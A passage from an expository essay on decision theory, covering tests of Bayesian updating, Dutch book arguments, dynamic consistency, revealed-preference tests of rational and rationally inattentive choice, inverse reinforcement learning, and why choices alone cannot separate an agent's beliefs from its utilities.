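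If there are finitely many states and the prior rules none of them out, any change in beliefs can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose everyone starts out 50% sure that the left door is safe and ends up 90% sure. They may have expected one of two equally likely signals, one that would raise their confidence to 90% and one that would lower it to 10%, and then all received the first. Their expected confidence was still 50%, as Bayes' rule requires, but they were wrong about how often each signal occurs.

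Stricter tests need stricter assumptions about what people may believe. Molavi shows that if people must be right about how often each signal occurs, their average belief afterwards must equal the prior. This rules out the move from 50% to 90%. Assuming only that they are right about which signals can occur also rules it out, because the prior must then lie strictly between some of the later beliefs, and here they are all 90%.

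Choices can still reveal some inconsistencies when we assume nothing about the agent's prior. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, Borhani and Green (2016) consider an observer who knows only what an agent would choose given each body of evidence. They ask when some prior, together with some utility for each option in each state, makes all these choices strictly best. If the evidence comes from a planned series of experiments, such a prior and utilities exist if and only if the agent already chooses an option whenever it would choose that option after every possible result of the next experiment.

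An agent violates this condition if it would open the left door after either signal, but would open the right door if it had to choose before the signal. Its value for each door before the signal is an average of its values for that door after the two signals, so if left is better after both, left must be better beforehand.

The condition depends on the possible results being mutually exclusive. One of Borhani and Green's counterexamples amounts to a prize hidden in one of five boxes, each equally likely. Bet A wins if the prize is in box 1, 2 or 3, and bet B wins if it is in box 4 or 5. Before any evidence, A is better, with a 3/5 chance of winning. Three facts the agent might learn are that the prize is in box 1, 4 or 5, that it is in box 2, 4 or 5, and that it is in box 3, 4 or 5. Given any one of these facts, B is better, with a 2/3 chance of winning. The agent is right to choose A now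 even though it would choose B after learning any one of them, because the three facts overlap and so cannot be the possible results of one experiment.

### Betting against an agent that updates badly

Everything so far assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. One defence of the rule is the diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

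Suppose an agent gives even odds to the two doors and regards the signal as 85% reliable. If the signal favours the left door, Bayes' rule would make it 85% sure that the left door is safe, but the agent plans to become only 70% sure. Before the signal, a bookmaker sells it two tickets:

- The first costs 85 and pays 100 if the left door is safe. The bookmaker refunds the price if the signal favours the right door.
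- The second costs 7.50 and pays 15 if the signal favours the left door.

Both prices are fair by the agent's own beliefs. If the signal favours the right door, the agent gets its refund and is down 7.50. If the signal favours the left door, the agent collects 15, but it now values the first ticket at only 70 and sells it back for that amount. It loses 15 on the first ticket and gains 7.50 on the second, so it is down 7.50 again. If the agent planned to become more than 85% sure, the bookmaker would buy the first ticket from the agent and later sell it back at the higher price, while still selling the agent a second ticket of suitable size. In general, the sure loss is the stake multiplied by the probability of the evidence and by the gap between the planned belief and the one Bayes' rule gives. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) describes a similar scheme in which three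 bets cost the agent two cents whatever happens.

According to Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, David Lewis proved the general theorem, and Paul Teller made it widely known in 1973. In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that nobody can guarantee a loss for an agent that obeys the laws of probability and updates by Bayes' rule. The converse is needed because the argument against other rules would fail if Bayes' rule had the same defect. It holds because every trade such an agent accepts has an expected value of zero under its prior. The total therefore also has an expected value of zero, so it cannot be a loss in every case.

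We need several premises to get from the theorem to a requirement of rationality. For example, the agent must be willing to buy or sell bets at prices equal to its degrees of belief, and to accept together any bets it would accept separately. An agent that dislikes risk may refuse such bets, though this is less of a problem when the stakes are small.

Another premise is that the agent knows in advance a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, each with a positive probability, and that its evidence will be exactly one of them. Rescorla notes several kinds of learning that do not fit. An agent may forget things, acquire new concepts, or have an experience that makes it more confident of something without making it certain. It may also measure a continuous quantity, such as a distance, for which every exact value has probability zero. Rescorla proves versions of both theorems for many cases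 of this last kind.

The bookmaker must also know in advance how the agent will update, because this determines whether to sell the first ticket to the agent or buy it from the agent. The bookmaker cannot exploit an agent that has no fixed rule for updating. The argument therefore supports a requirement on plans, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) accordingly concludes that an agent ought to plan to update by conditioning on its evidence.

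The most disputed premise is that if an agent is vulnerable to a sure loss, something is wrong with its beliefs. Rescorla observes that losing money is a practical defect, which does not imply that the beliefs are defective as beliefs. This objection is fair if the question is what one ought to believe. It matters less here, because coherence as used above is already about how well an agent's policy serves some goal.

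Another objection is that the same kind of argument supports a principle that a sensible agent should sometimes violate. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen constructed a Dutch book against anyone who violates a principle called Reflection. Under this principle, if you suppose that tomorrow you will be 90% sure of something, you should be 90% sure of it now on that supposition. But an agent might know that it is about to take a drug that will make it certain the left door is safe. It would be foolish to become certain now, even though a bookmaker who also knows about the drug can profit from the change in its belief.

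Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that do not. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some agents that doubt themselves. Gallow argues that diachronic Dutch book arguments for updating by Bayes' rule are invalid.

*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher, 1992) rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection but argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates the principle. Bayes' rule follows as a special case. The distinction between foreseeing such a change and carrying it out seems the most useful one for judging agents. The drugged agent foresees a change that it does not endorse, whereas the agent in the ticket example has chosen a bad rule.

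### Dynamic consistency

An agent can also lose by its own standards without a bookmaker. Return to the full two-door problem, in which the agent may walk away, and suppose it knows that it will receive two signals. Before they arrive, it compares opening a door if they agree with always walking away. Two correct signals have a probability of 0.7225 and two misleading ones 0.0225, so the plan to open is worth

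$$0.7225\times 10-0.0225\times 100\approx 5.$$

The agent therefore prefers this plan. But suppose that after two agreeing signals it becomes only 90% sure instead of 97%. Opening the door then seems worth $-1$, so it walks away. It abandons its original plan whichever way the signals agree. If it foresees this, it should be willing to pay almost 5 for a device that opens the door automatically. An agent's paying to remove its own later options is good evidence of this kind of conflict.

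Economists call the absence of such conflicts dynamic consistency. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) define it by comparing two plans that are identical up to now. If the agent will find one plan at least as good as the other at the next step, whatever it learns in between, it must find that plan at least as good now. They pair this with a condition often called consequentialism, under which the agent's preferences depend only on events that can still happen.

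For an agent that maximises expected utility at every point, these conditions hold if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule. One direction follows from averaging. Under Bayes' rule, the value of a plan at the start is

$$E[u\mid\pi]=\sum_o \Pr(o)\,E[u\mid o,\pi],$$

where $o$ is the next observation, here one that does not depend on the agent's action. If one plan is at least as good after every observation, its average must be at least as high. The other direction follows from examples like the one above, in which an agent that departs from Bayes' rule reverses a preference between some pair of plans.

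Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, keep most of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility, but replace his sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency. Under the sure-thing principle, a choice between two acts should not depend on events in which the acts give the same result. Epstein and Le Breton find that the agent must still act on probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, though its attitude to risk may differ from expected utility. Machina and Schmeidler (1994), in *Bayes Without Bernoulli*, likewise regard assigning and updating probabilities correctly as the essence of Bayesian rationality, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

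The main objection is that dynamic consistency rules out preferences that many people consider reasonable. Daniel Ellsberg's example uses an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". They prefer bets with known odds, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

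Now suppose they will first learn whether the ball is green. If it is, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both pairs offer the same choice between red and blue. A person who considers only what can still happen must then have the same preference in both pairs, and dynamic consistency requires them to have that preference at the start too. But their initial preferences in the two pairs were opposite. This is an instance of what Lapied and Toquebeuf call the "folk theorem" of decision theory, that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply the sure-thing principle.

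Epstein and Schneider show how an agent with a set of priors can still be dynamically consistent. It ranks each plan by its lowest expected utility under any of the priors and updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The set must also be "rectangular", meaning it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the next observation with another prior's beliefs after that observation.

In Ellsberg's urn, if the agent will learn whether the ball is green, this requirement removes the preference that the set of priors was meant to explain. Under one prior in the set, no ball is green. Under another, 60 are green, so any ball that is not green must be red. Combining the first prior's probability of green with the second's probabilities for a ball that is not green gives a prior on which every ball is red, although the agent knows that only 30 are. Once the set contains all such combinations,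 as dynamic consistency requires, the lowest probability of "blue or green" is 0 and that of "red or green" is 1/3, so the agent no longer prefers "blue or green".

Other papers relax the requirement or accept the conflict. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker version that allows for agents with several priors. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) studies consistent planning, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan it will actually carry out. The agent in *Non-Bayesian updating* gives too much weight to its prior or to new data, but anticipates this when it plans. Such agents can be orderly and predictable, so violating dynamic consistency does not show that an agent chooses randomly or has no goals.

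### Optimal from the start, or after every history

The test based on the set $K$ considers only the outcomes a policy is expected to produce from the start, so it ignores what the agent would do in situations its policy never leads to. Suppose the agent must pay 20 to enter the building with the two doors, where it can win at most 10. Its policy is to stay outside, but if it were inside, it would ignore the signals and open a door at random. This policy is optimal from the start, because the agent never enters.

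Histories that can arise while the agent follows its policy are on-path, and those that arise only if it departs from the policy are off-path. A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal after every on-path history with positive probability. Otherwise, the agent could switch to a better continuation after that history, which would raise its expected utility from the start by the improvement times the history's probability. This argument doesn't apply to off-path histories, because they have zero probability under the policy.

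Optimality after every history is a stronger requirement, because the policy must be the best continuation given the agent's beliefs at that point, even after mistakes and accidents. The agent outside the building fails it, since following the signals would be better once it was inside. An observer who watches only normal behaviour cannot tell this agent from one with a sensible plan for every situation. To tell them apart, the observer would have to put each agent inside the building or find out its whole policy.

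In this example, the agent's beliefs inside the building are well defined, because entering reveals nothing about the hazard. But an agent's beliefs can become undefined when it observes something to which it gave zero probability. Suppose an agent is certain that the signals are always right, and then receives one for each door. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the agent has no defined belief to act on. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, notes that an agent maximising expected utility is indifferent beforehand between all plans that differ only after such an event.

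One remedy is a conditional probability system, which gives the agent a belief for every event it might observe, including those it considered impossible. The version in Siniscalchi's paper requires a single sequence of ordinary priors that each give all these events positive probability, and whose conditional probabilities converge to all of the agent's beliefs. The agent then prefers one plan to another if, in every such sequence, the first plan does better under all the priors from some point onwards.

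Siniscalchi's example is a carmaker that is virtually certain neither battery nor fuel-cell cars will work. The carmaker does no research if it has to pay anything for it. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, the carmaker strictly prefers to do the research, whereas an ordinary expected-utility maximiser is indifferent because it gives success a probability of zero. The carmaker also has a strict preference about what to do next if batteries turn out to work. Those preferences depend on what it would believe about fuel cells after that surprise, so an observer can learn about these beliefs from choices the carmaker makes before any research begins.

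## If we know what an agent wants but not what it knew, which choices can we call irrational?

Outsiders often have a good idea of what an agent wants but not of what it knew. For example, a company wants profit, but few outsiders know what its managers had heard about a market when they decided to enter it. Even if an observer knows the agent's utility exactly and allows that it could have had any prior and any signals, some choices are still irrational, because no belief would make them the best choice.

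### A single choice

In a milder version of the two-door example, the safe door pays 10 and the other pays nothing. The agent can open a door or take a sure payment of 4.

| Choice | Payoff if the left door is safe | Payoff if the right door is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Open left | 10 | 0 |
| Open right | 0 | 10 |
| Take the sure payment | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin to pick a door (average) | 5 | 5 |

No belief makes the sure payment of 4 the best choice, though taking it may look like reasonable caution because each door pays nothing in one of the two states. An agent that gives the left door a probability $p$ of being safe expects $10p$ from the left door and $10(1-p)$ from the right, and the larger of these is always at least 5. We can show the same thing without referring to beliefs, because the coin toss has a higher expected payment than 4 in both states. If the sure payment were 6, it would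 be the best choice for any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin toss would no longer have a higher expected payment.

This is an instance of a general result that de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) call the Wald–Pearce lemma in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*. An action is not best under any belief if and only if some mixture of actions does strictly better in every state. The "if" direction is easy to show. A mixture that does better in every state also does better on average under any belief, so at least one of the actions in it must do better under that belief too.

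For the other half, imagine a game in which an opponent picks a belief and the agent picks a mixture to replace its action. The agent tries to maximize its gain from the replacement, and the opponent tries to minimize it. If the action is best under no belief, the agent can always gain when it moves after seeing the belief. By the min-max theorem, it can guarantee the same gain when it moves first. So a single mixture does better than the action under every belief, including beliefs that are certain of one state.

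With the original payoffs of 10, −100 and 0, the lemma does not show any of the agent's possible choices to be irrational. Opening a given door is best if the agent is confident enough that it is the right one, and walking away is best if the agent is unsure.

### A sequence of choices

An agent that acts several times may learn something between actions. De Oliveira and Lamba's observer sees a single sequence of actions and knows the agent's payoff from every possible sequence in every state. The observer does not know the agent's prior or signals, but assumes that the state is fixed and that the signals do not depend on what the agent does. To rationalise the sequence, the observer must find a prior and signals under which an optimal policy produces it with positive probability.

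In one of their examples, a project needs two rounds of investment that cost 1 each. It returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A chief executive invests in the first round and then pulls back, losing 1 whatever the conditions. Critics might call the executive incompetent, since never investing would have lost nothing, but the executive may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

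The critics' advice amounts to "don't invest if you are going to pull back". The executive could not have followed it, because the executive did not know at the time how things would go. The executive could have followed the simpler advice never to invest, but that would have given up a profit of 2 whenever conditions were good.

De Oliveira and Lamba therefore consider only advice that the agent could have followed. A deviation rule $D$ replaces each sequence of actions the agent might take with another sequence, or with a lottery over sequences. What it prescribes at each step may depend on what the agent would have done up to that step, but not on what it would have done later. A sequence $a$ is truly dominated if some deviation rule satisfies

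$$u(D(a),s)>u(a,s)\ \text{ for every state } s,\qquad u(D(c),s)\ge u(c,s)\ \text{ for every sequence } c \text{ and state } s.$$

The rule must improve on the observed sequence in every state and never leave the agent worse off when the agent would have done something else. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an observer can rationalise a sequence if and only if it is not truly dominated.

Their other main example is a firm that must bet on one of two technologies, X or Y. It can bet now or wait one period, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

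| State | Bet on X now | Bet on Y now | Wait, then bet on X | Wait, then bet on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | 5 | 3 | $5\delta$ | $3\delta$ |
| Y is better | 3 | 5 | $3\delta$ | $5\delta$ |

If the firm waits, it gets at most $5\delta$, while any immediate bet pays at least 3, so waiting is irrational if $\delta$ is below 0.6. A deviation rule raises this threshold to 0.8. The rule tells the firm to toss a coin between X and Y whenever it was going to wait, and to leave its immediate bets alone. Tossing the coin pays 4 on average in either state, which is more than $5\delta$ when $\delta$ is below 0.8, so waiting is dominated.

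The firm would always do better by placing now whichever bet it would have placed later, but this is not a valid deviation rule because the firm does not yet know which bet that is. Waiting can be rational if $\delta$ is at least 0.8. A firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn the truth next period gets $5\delta$ by waiting and 4 by betting now.

We can prove that true dominance rules out a sequence by applying the deviation rule to any policy that sometimes produces it. The agent gains whenever it would have produced the sequence and never loses otherwise, so the original policy was not optimal.

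The converse takes two steps. First, the observer can replace the agent's signals with recommendations, since an agent that acts optimally on its signals would also be willing to follow a recommendation to take the same actions. A prior and a set of signals then reduce to a joint distribution over recommendations and states. If the observer cannot rationalise the sequence, then for every such distribution that sometimes recommends it, some deviation rule makes the agent better off. Second, a switching argument like the one for a single choice gives one rule that makes the agent better off under all these distributions. Some of them almost always recommend something else, so the rule cannot make the agent worse off when other sequences are recommended.

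A computer can do the search by linear programming, as with Afriat's test for shoppers. The observer does not need to know the agent's prior, as long as it gives every state some probability, because the first signal could have moved the agent from any such prior to any other. De Oliveira and Lamba credit Andrew Caplin with the point that even an agent that violates Bayes' rule can produce only the same sequences as one that obeys it, provided both agents rule out the same states. An observer who sees only one sequence of actions therefore cannot detect the bad updating that the bookmaker exploited.

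### When the agent's actions bring information

The assumption that signals do not depend on actions excludes many ordinary problems, including the original tiger problem, in which the agent gives up some reward to listen. If it would hear the same sounds anyway, it would have no reason to give up that reward.

In *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, Makris and Renou (2021) remove this assumption, building on a 2019 version of de Oliveira and Lamba's paper. In their example, an agent chooses left, centre or right in each of two periods. Left always yields 0, centre yields 1 in one state, and right yields 1 in the other. An agent that plays left and then centre seems to have wasted the first period. The sequence is truly dominated, because tossing a coin between centre and right in the first period would have yielded an extra half on average in either state.

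But suppose the agent learns the state if it plays left first, and otherwise learns nothing. With even prior odds, it expects a total payoff of 1 whether it plays left and then chooses correctly or guesses twice, so playing left is tied for optimal. With any other prior, it would do better to guess twice.

Makris and Renou call a sequence of actions surely dominated if some plan of deviation guarantees an improvement on it, and no loss on any other sequence, whatever the state and whatever signals follow the deviation. An observer who allows information to depend on actions can rationalise exactly the sequences that are not surely dominated. Every surely dominated sequence is also truly dominated, but some truly dominated sequences are not surely dominated, so this observer can call fewer agents irrational.

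### Data on many choices

A single sequence cannot show that the executive who pulled back acted irrationally, but the records of many similar firms might. Suppose every firm that invested had stayed out instead. Those that pulled back would each have gained 1, and those that carried on would each have lost at most 2. If more than two thirds of the firms that invested pulled back, the total gains would exceed the total losses whatever the conditions were, so the firms' behaviour was not optimal.

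De Oliveira and Lamba show that two thirds is the exact limit. It can arise if conditions are good half the time and firms learn nothing before the first round. Before the second round, two thirds of the firms with good conditions learn that they have them. The other firms make up two thirds of the total, and their chance of good conditions has fallen to a quarter, so pulling back is as good for them as carrying on.

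This reasoning requires firms to receive independent signals. If they all read the same newspaper, one good headline followed by a bad one could lead every firm to invest and then pull back, without any of them being irrational.

The observer can be stricter still with a record of the true state on each occasion. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, study this case for single choices. Let $P(a\mid s)$ be how often the agent chooses action $a$ when the state is $s$, and let $b_0(s)$ be the prior. The agent satisfies the condition they call "no improving action switches" if, for every action $a$ that it takes and every alternative $a'$,

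$$\sum_s b_0(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,\big[u(a,s)-u(a',s)\big]\ge 0.$$

If the condition fails, the agent would have done better on average by taking $a'$ every time it took $a$. It needed no further information to make this switch, since it knew which action it was about to take.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely and the agent earns 1 for choosing $a$ in state 1 or $b$ in state 2, and nothing otherwise.

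| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses $a$ in state 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chooses $a$ in state 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of state 1, given that it chose $a$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Probability of state 2, given that it chose $b$ | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Average payoff | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average payoff if it swapped its actions | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Agent A makes many mistakes, but it passes, because each action is right more often than not when A takes it. Agent B fails, since it would do better to choose $b$ whenever it now chooses $a$, and the reverse. In this problem an agent passes exactly when it chooses $a$ at least as often in state 1 as in state 2. No single choice by B is irrational, because either action is best under some belief. B's mistake shows only in how its choices line up with the truth over many occasions. (If the observer did not know the utility, B might simply prefer to be wrong.)

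The condition is necessary because the probabilities in the third and fourth rows are averages of the beliefs the agent held when it took each action. If $a$ was best under each of those beliefs, it is also best under their average. The condition is sufficient because the observer can suppose that the agent received just one signal for each action. The averages are then the agent's beliefs, and each action is best under the corresponding belief.

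### Choosing what to find out

An agent that ignores all evidence and tosses a coin also passes this test when the two states are equally likely. It may have no information, or looking may be too much trouble. To judge whether an agent looks carefully enough, the observer needs to see it face several problems with different stakes.

In models of what economists call rational inattention, an agent chooses its information as well as its actions. It weighs the expected payoff from better information against the money, time or effort needed to get it. The observer does not know how much is needed, but assumes that the same information takes the same amount in every problem.

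In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test for this model, called "no improving attention cycles". Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a short derivation. Let $G(m,n)$ be the expected payoff in problem $m$ from the information the agent used in problem $n$, if it then acts as well as it can, and let $K_n$ be the cost of that information. With two problems, an optimal agent must satisfy

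$$G(1,1)-K_1\ge G(1,2)-K_2,\qquad G(2,2)-K_2\ge G(2,1)-K_1.$$

When we add these inequalities, the costs cancel:

$$G(1,1)+G(2,2)\ge G(1,2)+G(2,1).$$

So the agent cannot raise its total payoff by swapping the information it uses in the two problems. With more problems, the same must hold for every cycle in which the agent handles each problem with the information it used in the next.

The observer does not see the agent's information, so they use the information revealed by its actions, as if the agent had received one signal for each action. This can understate what the agent knew, but the test is still fair because the revealed information is worth just as much as the real information in the problem where the agent used it, and no more than the real information in any other problem.

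Suppose an agent earns 5 points for matching the state in one problem and 95 in another, and is right 80% of the time in the first but only 65% in the second. It earns an average of 4 points in the first problem and 61.75 in the second, or 65.75 in total. If it swapped the information it used in the two problems, its average total would be 79.25. No cost of information can explain these choices, because the total cost would be the same after the swap.

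An agent passes the test if it is 60% accurate when a correct answer earns 5 points and 80% accurate when it earns 95. The agent did not think the extra accuracy worth having for a gain of $0.2\times5=1$ point, but did for a gain of $0.2\times95=19$, so the extra cost must lie between 1 and 19 points.

An agent that passes both tests behaves as if it were optimal for some cost of information, and one that fails either does not. The cost function can take almost any form, so the model allows a wide range of behavior. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter model, in which the agent has a fixed capacity for information. Such an agent could have used the information from any problem in all the others, so the information it used in one problem should never let it do better in another than it actually did. In the example above, its accuracy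 would have to be the same for 5 points as for 95.

### An experiment with red and blue balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) ran these tests on students at New York University and Columbia. In one experiment, each screen showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. The student chose between two actions, one that paid off if 49 balls were red and one that paid off if 51 were. The reward for a correct choice was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each student faced every reward level 50 times. There was no time limit, so students could be right every time by counting the balls, but very few did.

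The points were chances of winning a $40 prize. Someone who maximises expected utility values a 10% chance of a prize exactly twice as much as a 5% chance, however they feel about money or risk, so Dean and Neligh could treat the students' utilities as known.

In this design, a student satisfies the condition on actions if they choose each action at least as often in the state where it earns the reward as in the other state. They satisfy the condition on attention if their accuracy never falls as the reward rises. The pooled data strongly supported both conditions, and 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either.

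Dean and Neligh call this an undemanding test. Fifty trials at each level are also too few to detect small violations in one student. If a student's accuracy fell from 75% to 65% as the reward rose, the drop would be only about one standard error. The result is good evidence that most of the students did not behave like Agent B, but weaker evidence that each of them allocated attention optimally.

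In another of their experiments, each student faced two problems, in random order. One was a choice between a sure 50 points and a modest gamble that gave a little more than 50 in one state and less in the other. With so little at stake, it was hardly worth finding out the state. The other problem added a third option, which gave 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. The students chose the modest gamble more often when the third option was available. If their information were fixed, an extra option should only draw choices away from the others. Under rational inattention, the third option made it worthwhile to look carefully, and those who looked sometimes found that the modest gamble was best.

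### Inferring the aims of machines

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The classical methods assume that the agent is optimal and look for rewards that fit its behaviour. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) first uses the economists' conditions to check whether the agent could be optimal at all.

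They study agents that gather evidence for as long as they like, at a cost, and then stop and act. One example is an agent that pays 1 for each signal and must eventually open one of the two doors. The observer knows the true state and sees the agent's final action, but doesn't see the signals or know how reliable they are. The agent faces several environments, in which the signals have the same reliability and cost but mistakes have different costs. The observer checks whether some set of costs would make the agent's strategy in each environment at least as good there as the strategies it used in the others.

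If such costs exist, there is usually a range of them, and adding environments narrows the range. In an example where the agent gathers evidence for and against a hypothesis, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also chose one estimate from the range, which recovered the costs of mistakes with up to 95% accuracy. The observer can check the inequalities without solving the agent's POMDP, which would be much harder.

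Krishnamurthy's main application is to an adversary's radar that chooses how to observe its targets. An outside observer who doesn't know how good the radar's sensors are may want to know whether it is optimising, and for what. Testing this requires the radar to operate in at least two environments, because in a single one some cost of information can explain any degree of care in observing.

This approach is limited because it compares an agent's strategy only with others the agent has been seen to use. An agent that always buys one signal and opens the door that then looks better will pass the test, even if a second signal would have been well worth buying when the hazard was worse. The observer has never seen the agent buy a second signal, so has no better strategy for comparison.

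### What the tests assume

| Test | What the observer sees | Agent's prior | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by a mixture | one action | any | known |
| True dominance | one sequence of actions, with signals that do not depend on them | any | known |
| Sure dominance | one sequence of actions | any | known |
| No improving action switches | how often the agent takes each action in each state | the true frequencies of the states | known |
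| No improving attention cycles | the same, in several problems | the true frequencies, the same in every problem | known, apart from the cost of information |

The assumption about the prior can change the verdict. Agent A, which chooses $a$ with probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, passed when the states were equally likely. If state 1 instead has a probability of 0.8, it is twice as likely as state 2 even when A chooses $b$, so A should always choose $a$. But A may not know that state 1 is so common. If it believes the states are equally likely, its choices are optimal given that belief. Dean and Neligh told their students the odds, and when they varied the probability of one state from 0.5 to 0.85, they found little sign that the students ignored the odds.

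The test also assumes that the agent understands its own signals. If Agent B had read every signal backwards, it would have failed the test despite choosing what seemed best each time. Failure may therefore mean that an agent has false beliefs, not that it chose badly given what it believed. Caplin and Martin call the assumption rational expectations, meaning that the agent knows how its perceptions relate to the consequences of its actions, and they justify it by supposing that the agent has had plenty of practice. Without the assumption, any pattern of choices would fit some distorted view of the world. In the 2011 version of their paper, they report an experiment in which people made substantial mistakes but always satisfied the condition on action switches.

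Mistakes about the agent's utility matter too. In particular, an observer who underestimates the agent's aversion to risk can mistake rational choices for irrational ones. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that if an observer can rationalise a sequence of choices for one agent, they can also rationalise it for any more risk-averse agent. For example, the agent that took a sure payment of 4 was irrational if its utility was the payoff itself. But suppose its utility was the square root of the payoff. The sure payment was then worth 2 and a door that was safe with probability $p$ was worth about $3.16p$, so taking the 4 was the best choice if the agent gave each door less than a 63% chance of being safe.

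## Can choices reveal beliefs and utilities separately?

An observer who knows what an agent wants can sometimes show that no belief would justify its choices. If the observer knows neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs, the problem is harder, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

Two agents face the two doors. Both start with even odds and gain 10 from opening the safe door. The trusting agent is the original one, with $q=0.85$ and a loss of 100. The doubtful agent thinks each signal is right with probability 0.7, but would lose only 40.

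| Lead of one door, in signals | Trusting agent's belief | Does it open? (threshold 0.909) | Doubtful agent's belief | Does it open? (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0.85 | no | 0.7 | no |
| 2 | 0.970 | yes | 0.845 | yes |
| 3 | 0.995 | yes | 0.927 | yes |

The two agents open the same doors after every possible sequence of signals, so an observer could never tell them apart by their choices, even though they disagree about how good the evidence is and how bad the hazard would be.

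### Trading probability against stakes

The trade-off is easier to see in odds. Write $r=q/(1-q)$ for the factor by which one signal multiplies the agent's odds. After a lead of $n$ signals, the odds that the favoured door is safe are $r^n$, and the agent opens the door if

$$r^n>\frac{l}{g}.$$

An agent opens after a lead of two but not after a lead of one if $l/g$ lies between $r$ and $r^2$. For $q=0.85$ and a gain of 10, any loss between about 57 and 321 produces this behaviour. For $q=0.7$ and the same gain, the range is about 23 to 54. Every accuracy between 0.5 and 1 has such a range, so the agent's choices alone put no limit on how reliable it thinks the signals are. If the observer knew that the loss was ten times the gain, they could conclude that $q$ was between 0.76 and 0.91.

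An observer who can change the gain learns much more. After a lead of $n$, the agent opens once the gain exceeds $l/r^n$. The trusting agent needs a gain of about 17.6 to open after one signal and 3.1 after two, while the doubtful agent needs about 17.1 and 7.3. Dividing each agent's first threshold by its second gives $r$, which is 5.67 for the trusting agent and 2.33 for the doubtful one. Multiplying the first threshold by $r$ then gives the loss $l$. This separates belief from utility, at least if both agents start with even odds, update by Bayes' rule and value the gain in proportion to its size.

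The assumption of even odds is the weak point. Suppose a third agent, the confident agent, agrees with the trusting agent about the signals but starts out 80% sure that the left door is safe. It also cares four times as much about payoffs when the right door is the safe one. A gain of 10 and a loss of 100 are worth 6.25 and 62.5 to it if the left door is safe, and 25 and 250 if the right door is safe. Before any signals, opening the left door is worth

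$$0.8\times 6.25-0.2\times 250=-45,$$

which is exactly what it is worth to the trusting agent. The same is true of the right door. Signals multiply the corresponding terms for both agents by the same factors, so they agree after every sequence of signals. Changing the gain does not help either, because each agent rescales the new gain in the same way as the old one.

This works for any decision problem in which the agent's actions cannot change the state $s$. Let $p$ be the agent's prior and $p'$ any other prior that rules out the same states. Then

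$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s p'(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\,u(a,s)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is a new utility function that, combined with the new prior, fits the agent's choices equally well. In a POMDP, the same substitution works for the prior over starting states if utility can depend on the starting state. An observer who doesn't restrict utility can therefore fit the same choices with almost any prior.

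### How Savage obtained a unique probability

This seems to contradict a famous result. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived expected utility from axioms that also give an agent a single set of probabilities.

Savage's method relies on bets. If an agent would rather win a prize when the left door is safe than when a coin lands heads, it presumably thinks the left door has a better than even chance of being safe. His axioms require the agent to rank prizes in the same way whatever the state, and to prefer betting on the same event whatever the size of the prize. They also require that we can divide the possibilities as finely as we like, for example by adding long runs of coin tosses. Comparing a bet on the door with bets on many such runs narrows the agent's probability to one number.

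Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). They let each act give the agent a lottery with known odds in every state. If preferences between such acts obey the usual axioms of expected utility, the value of an act is a sum of terms $U_s$, one for each state. If the agent also ranks lotteries in the same way in every state, the terms must have the form

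$$U_s=k_s\,u+c_s,$$

where $u$ is a single utility function and $k_s$ is positive for any state that matters to the agent. Dividing each $k_s$ by their total gives numbers that add up to 1, and Anscombe and Aumann treat these as the agent's probabilities.

But $k_s$ is the product of the state's probability and how much the agent cares about payoffs in that state. In the two-door problem, the trusting agent's weights are $0.5\times1$ for both states. The confident agent's are $0.8\times0.625$ and $0.2\times2.5$, which also come to 0.5 each. The confident agent therefore has the same preferences between acts as the trusting agent, and it obeys every axiom. Savage's method and Anscombe and Aumann's would both assign it even odds, although its actual probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

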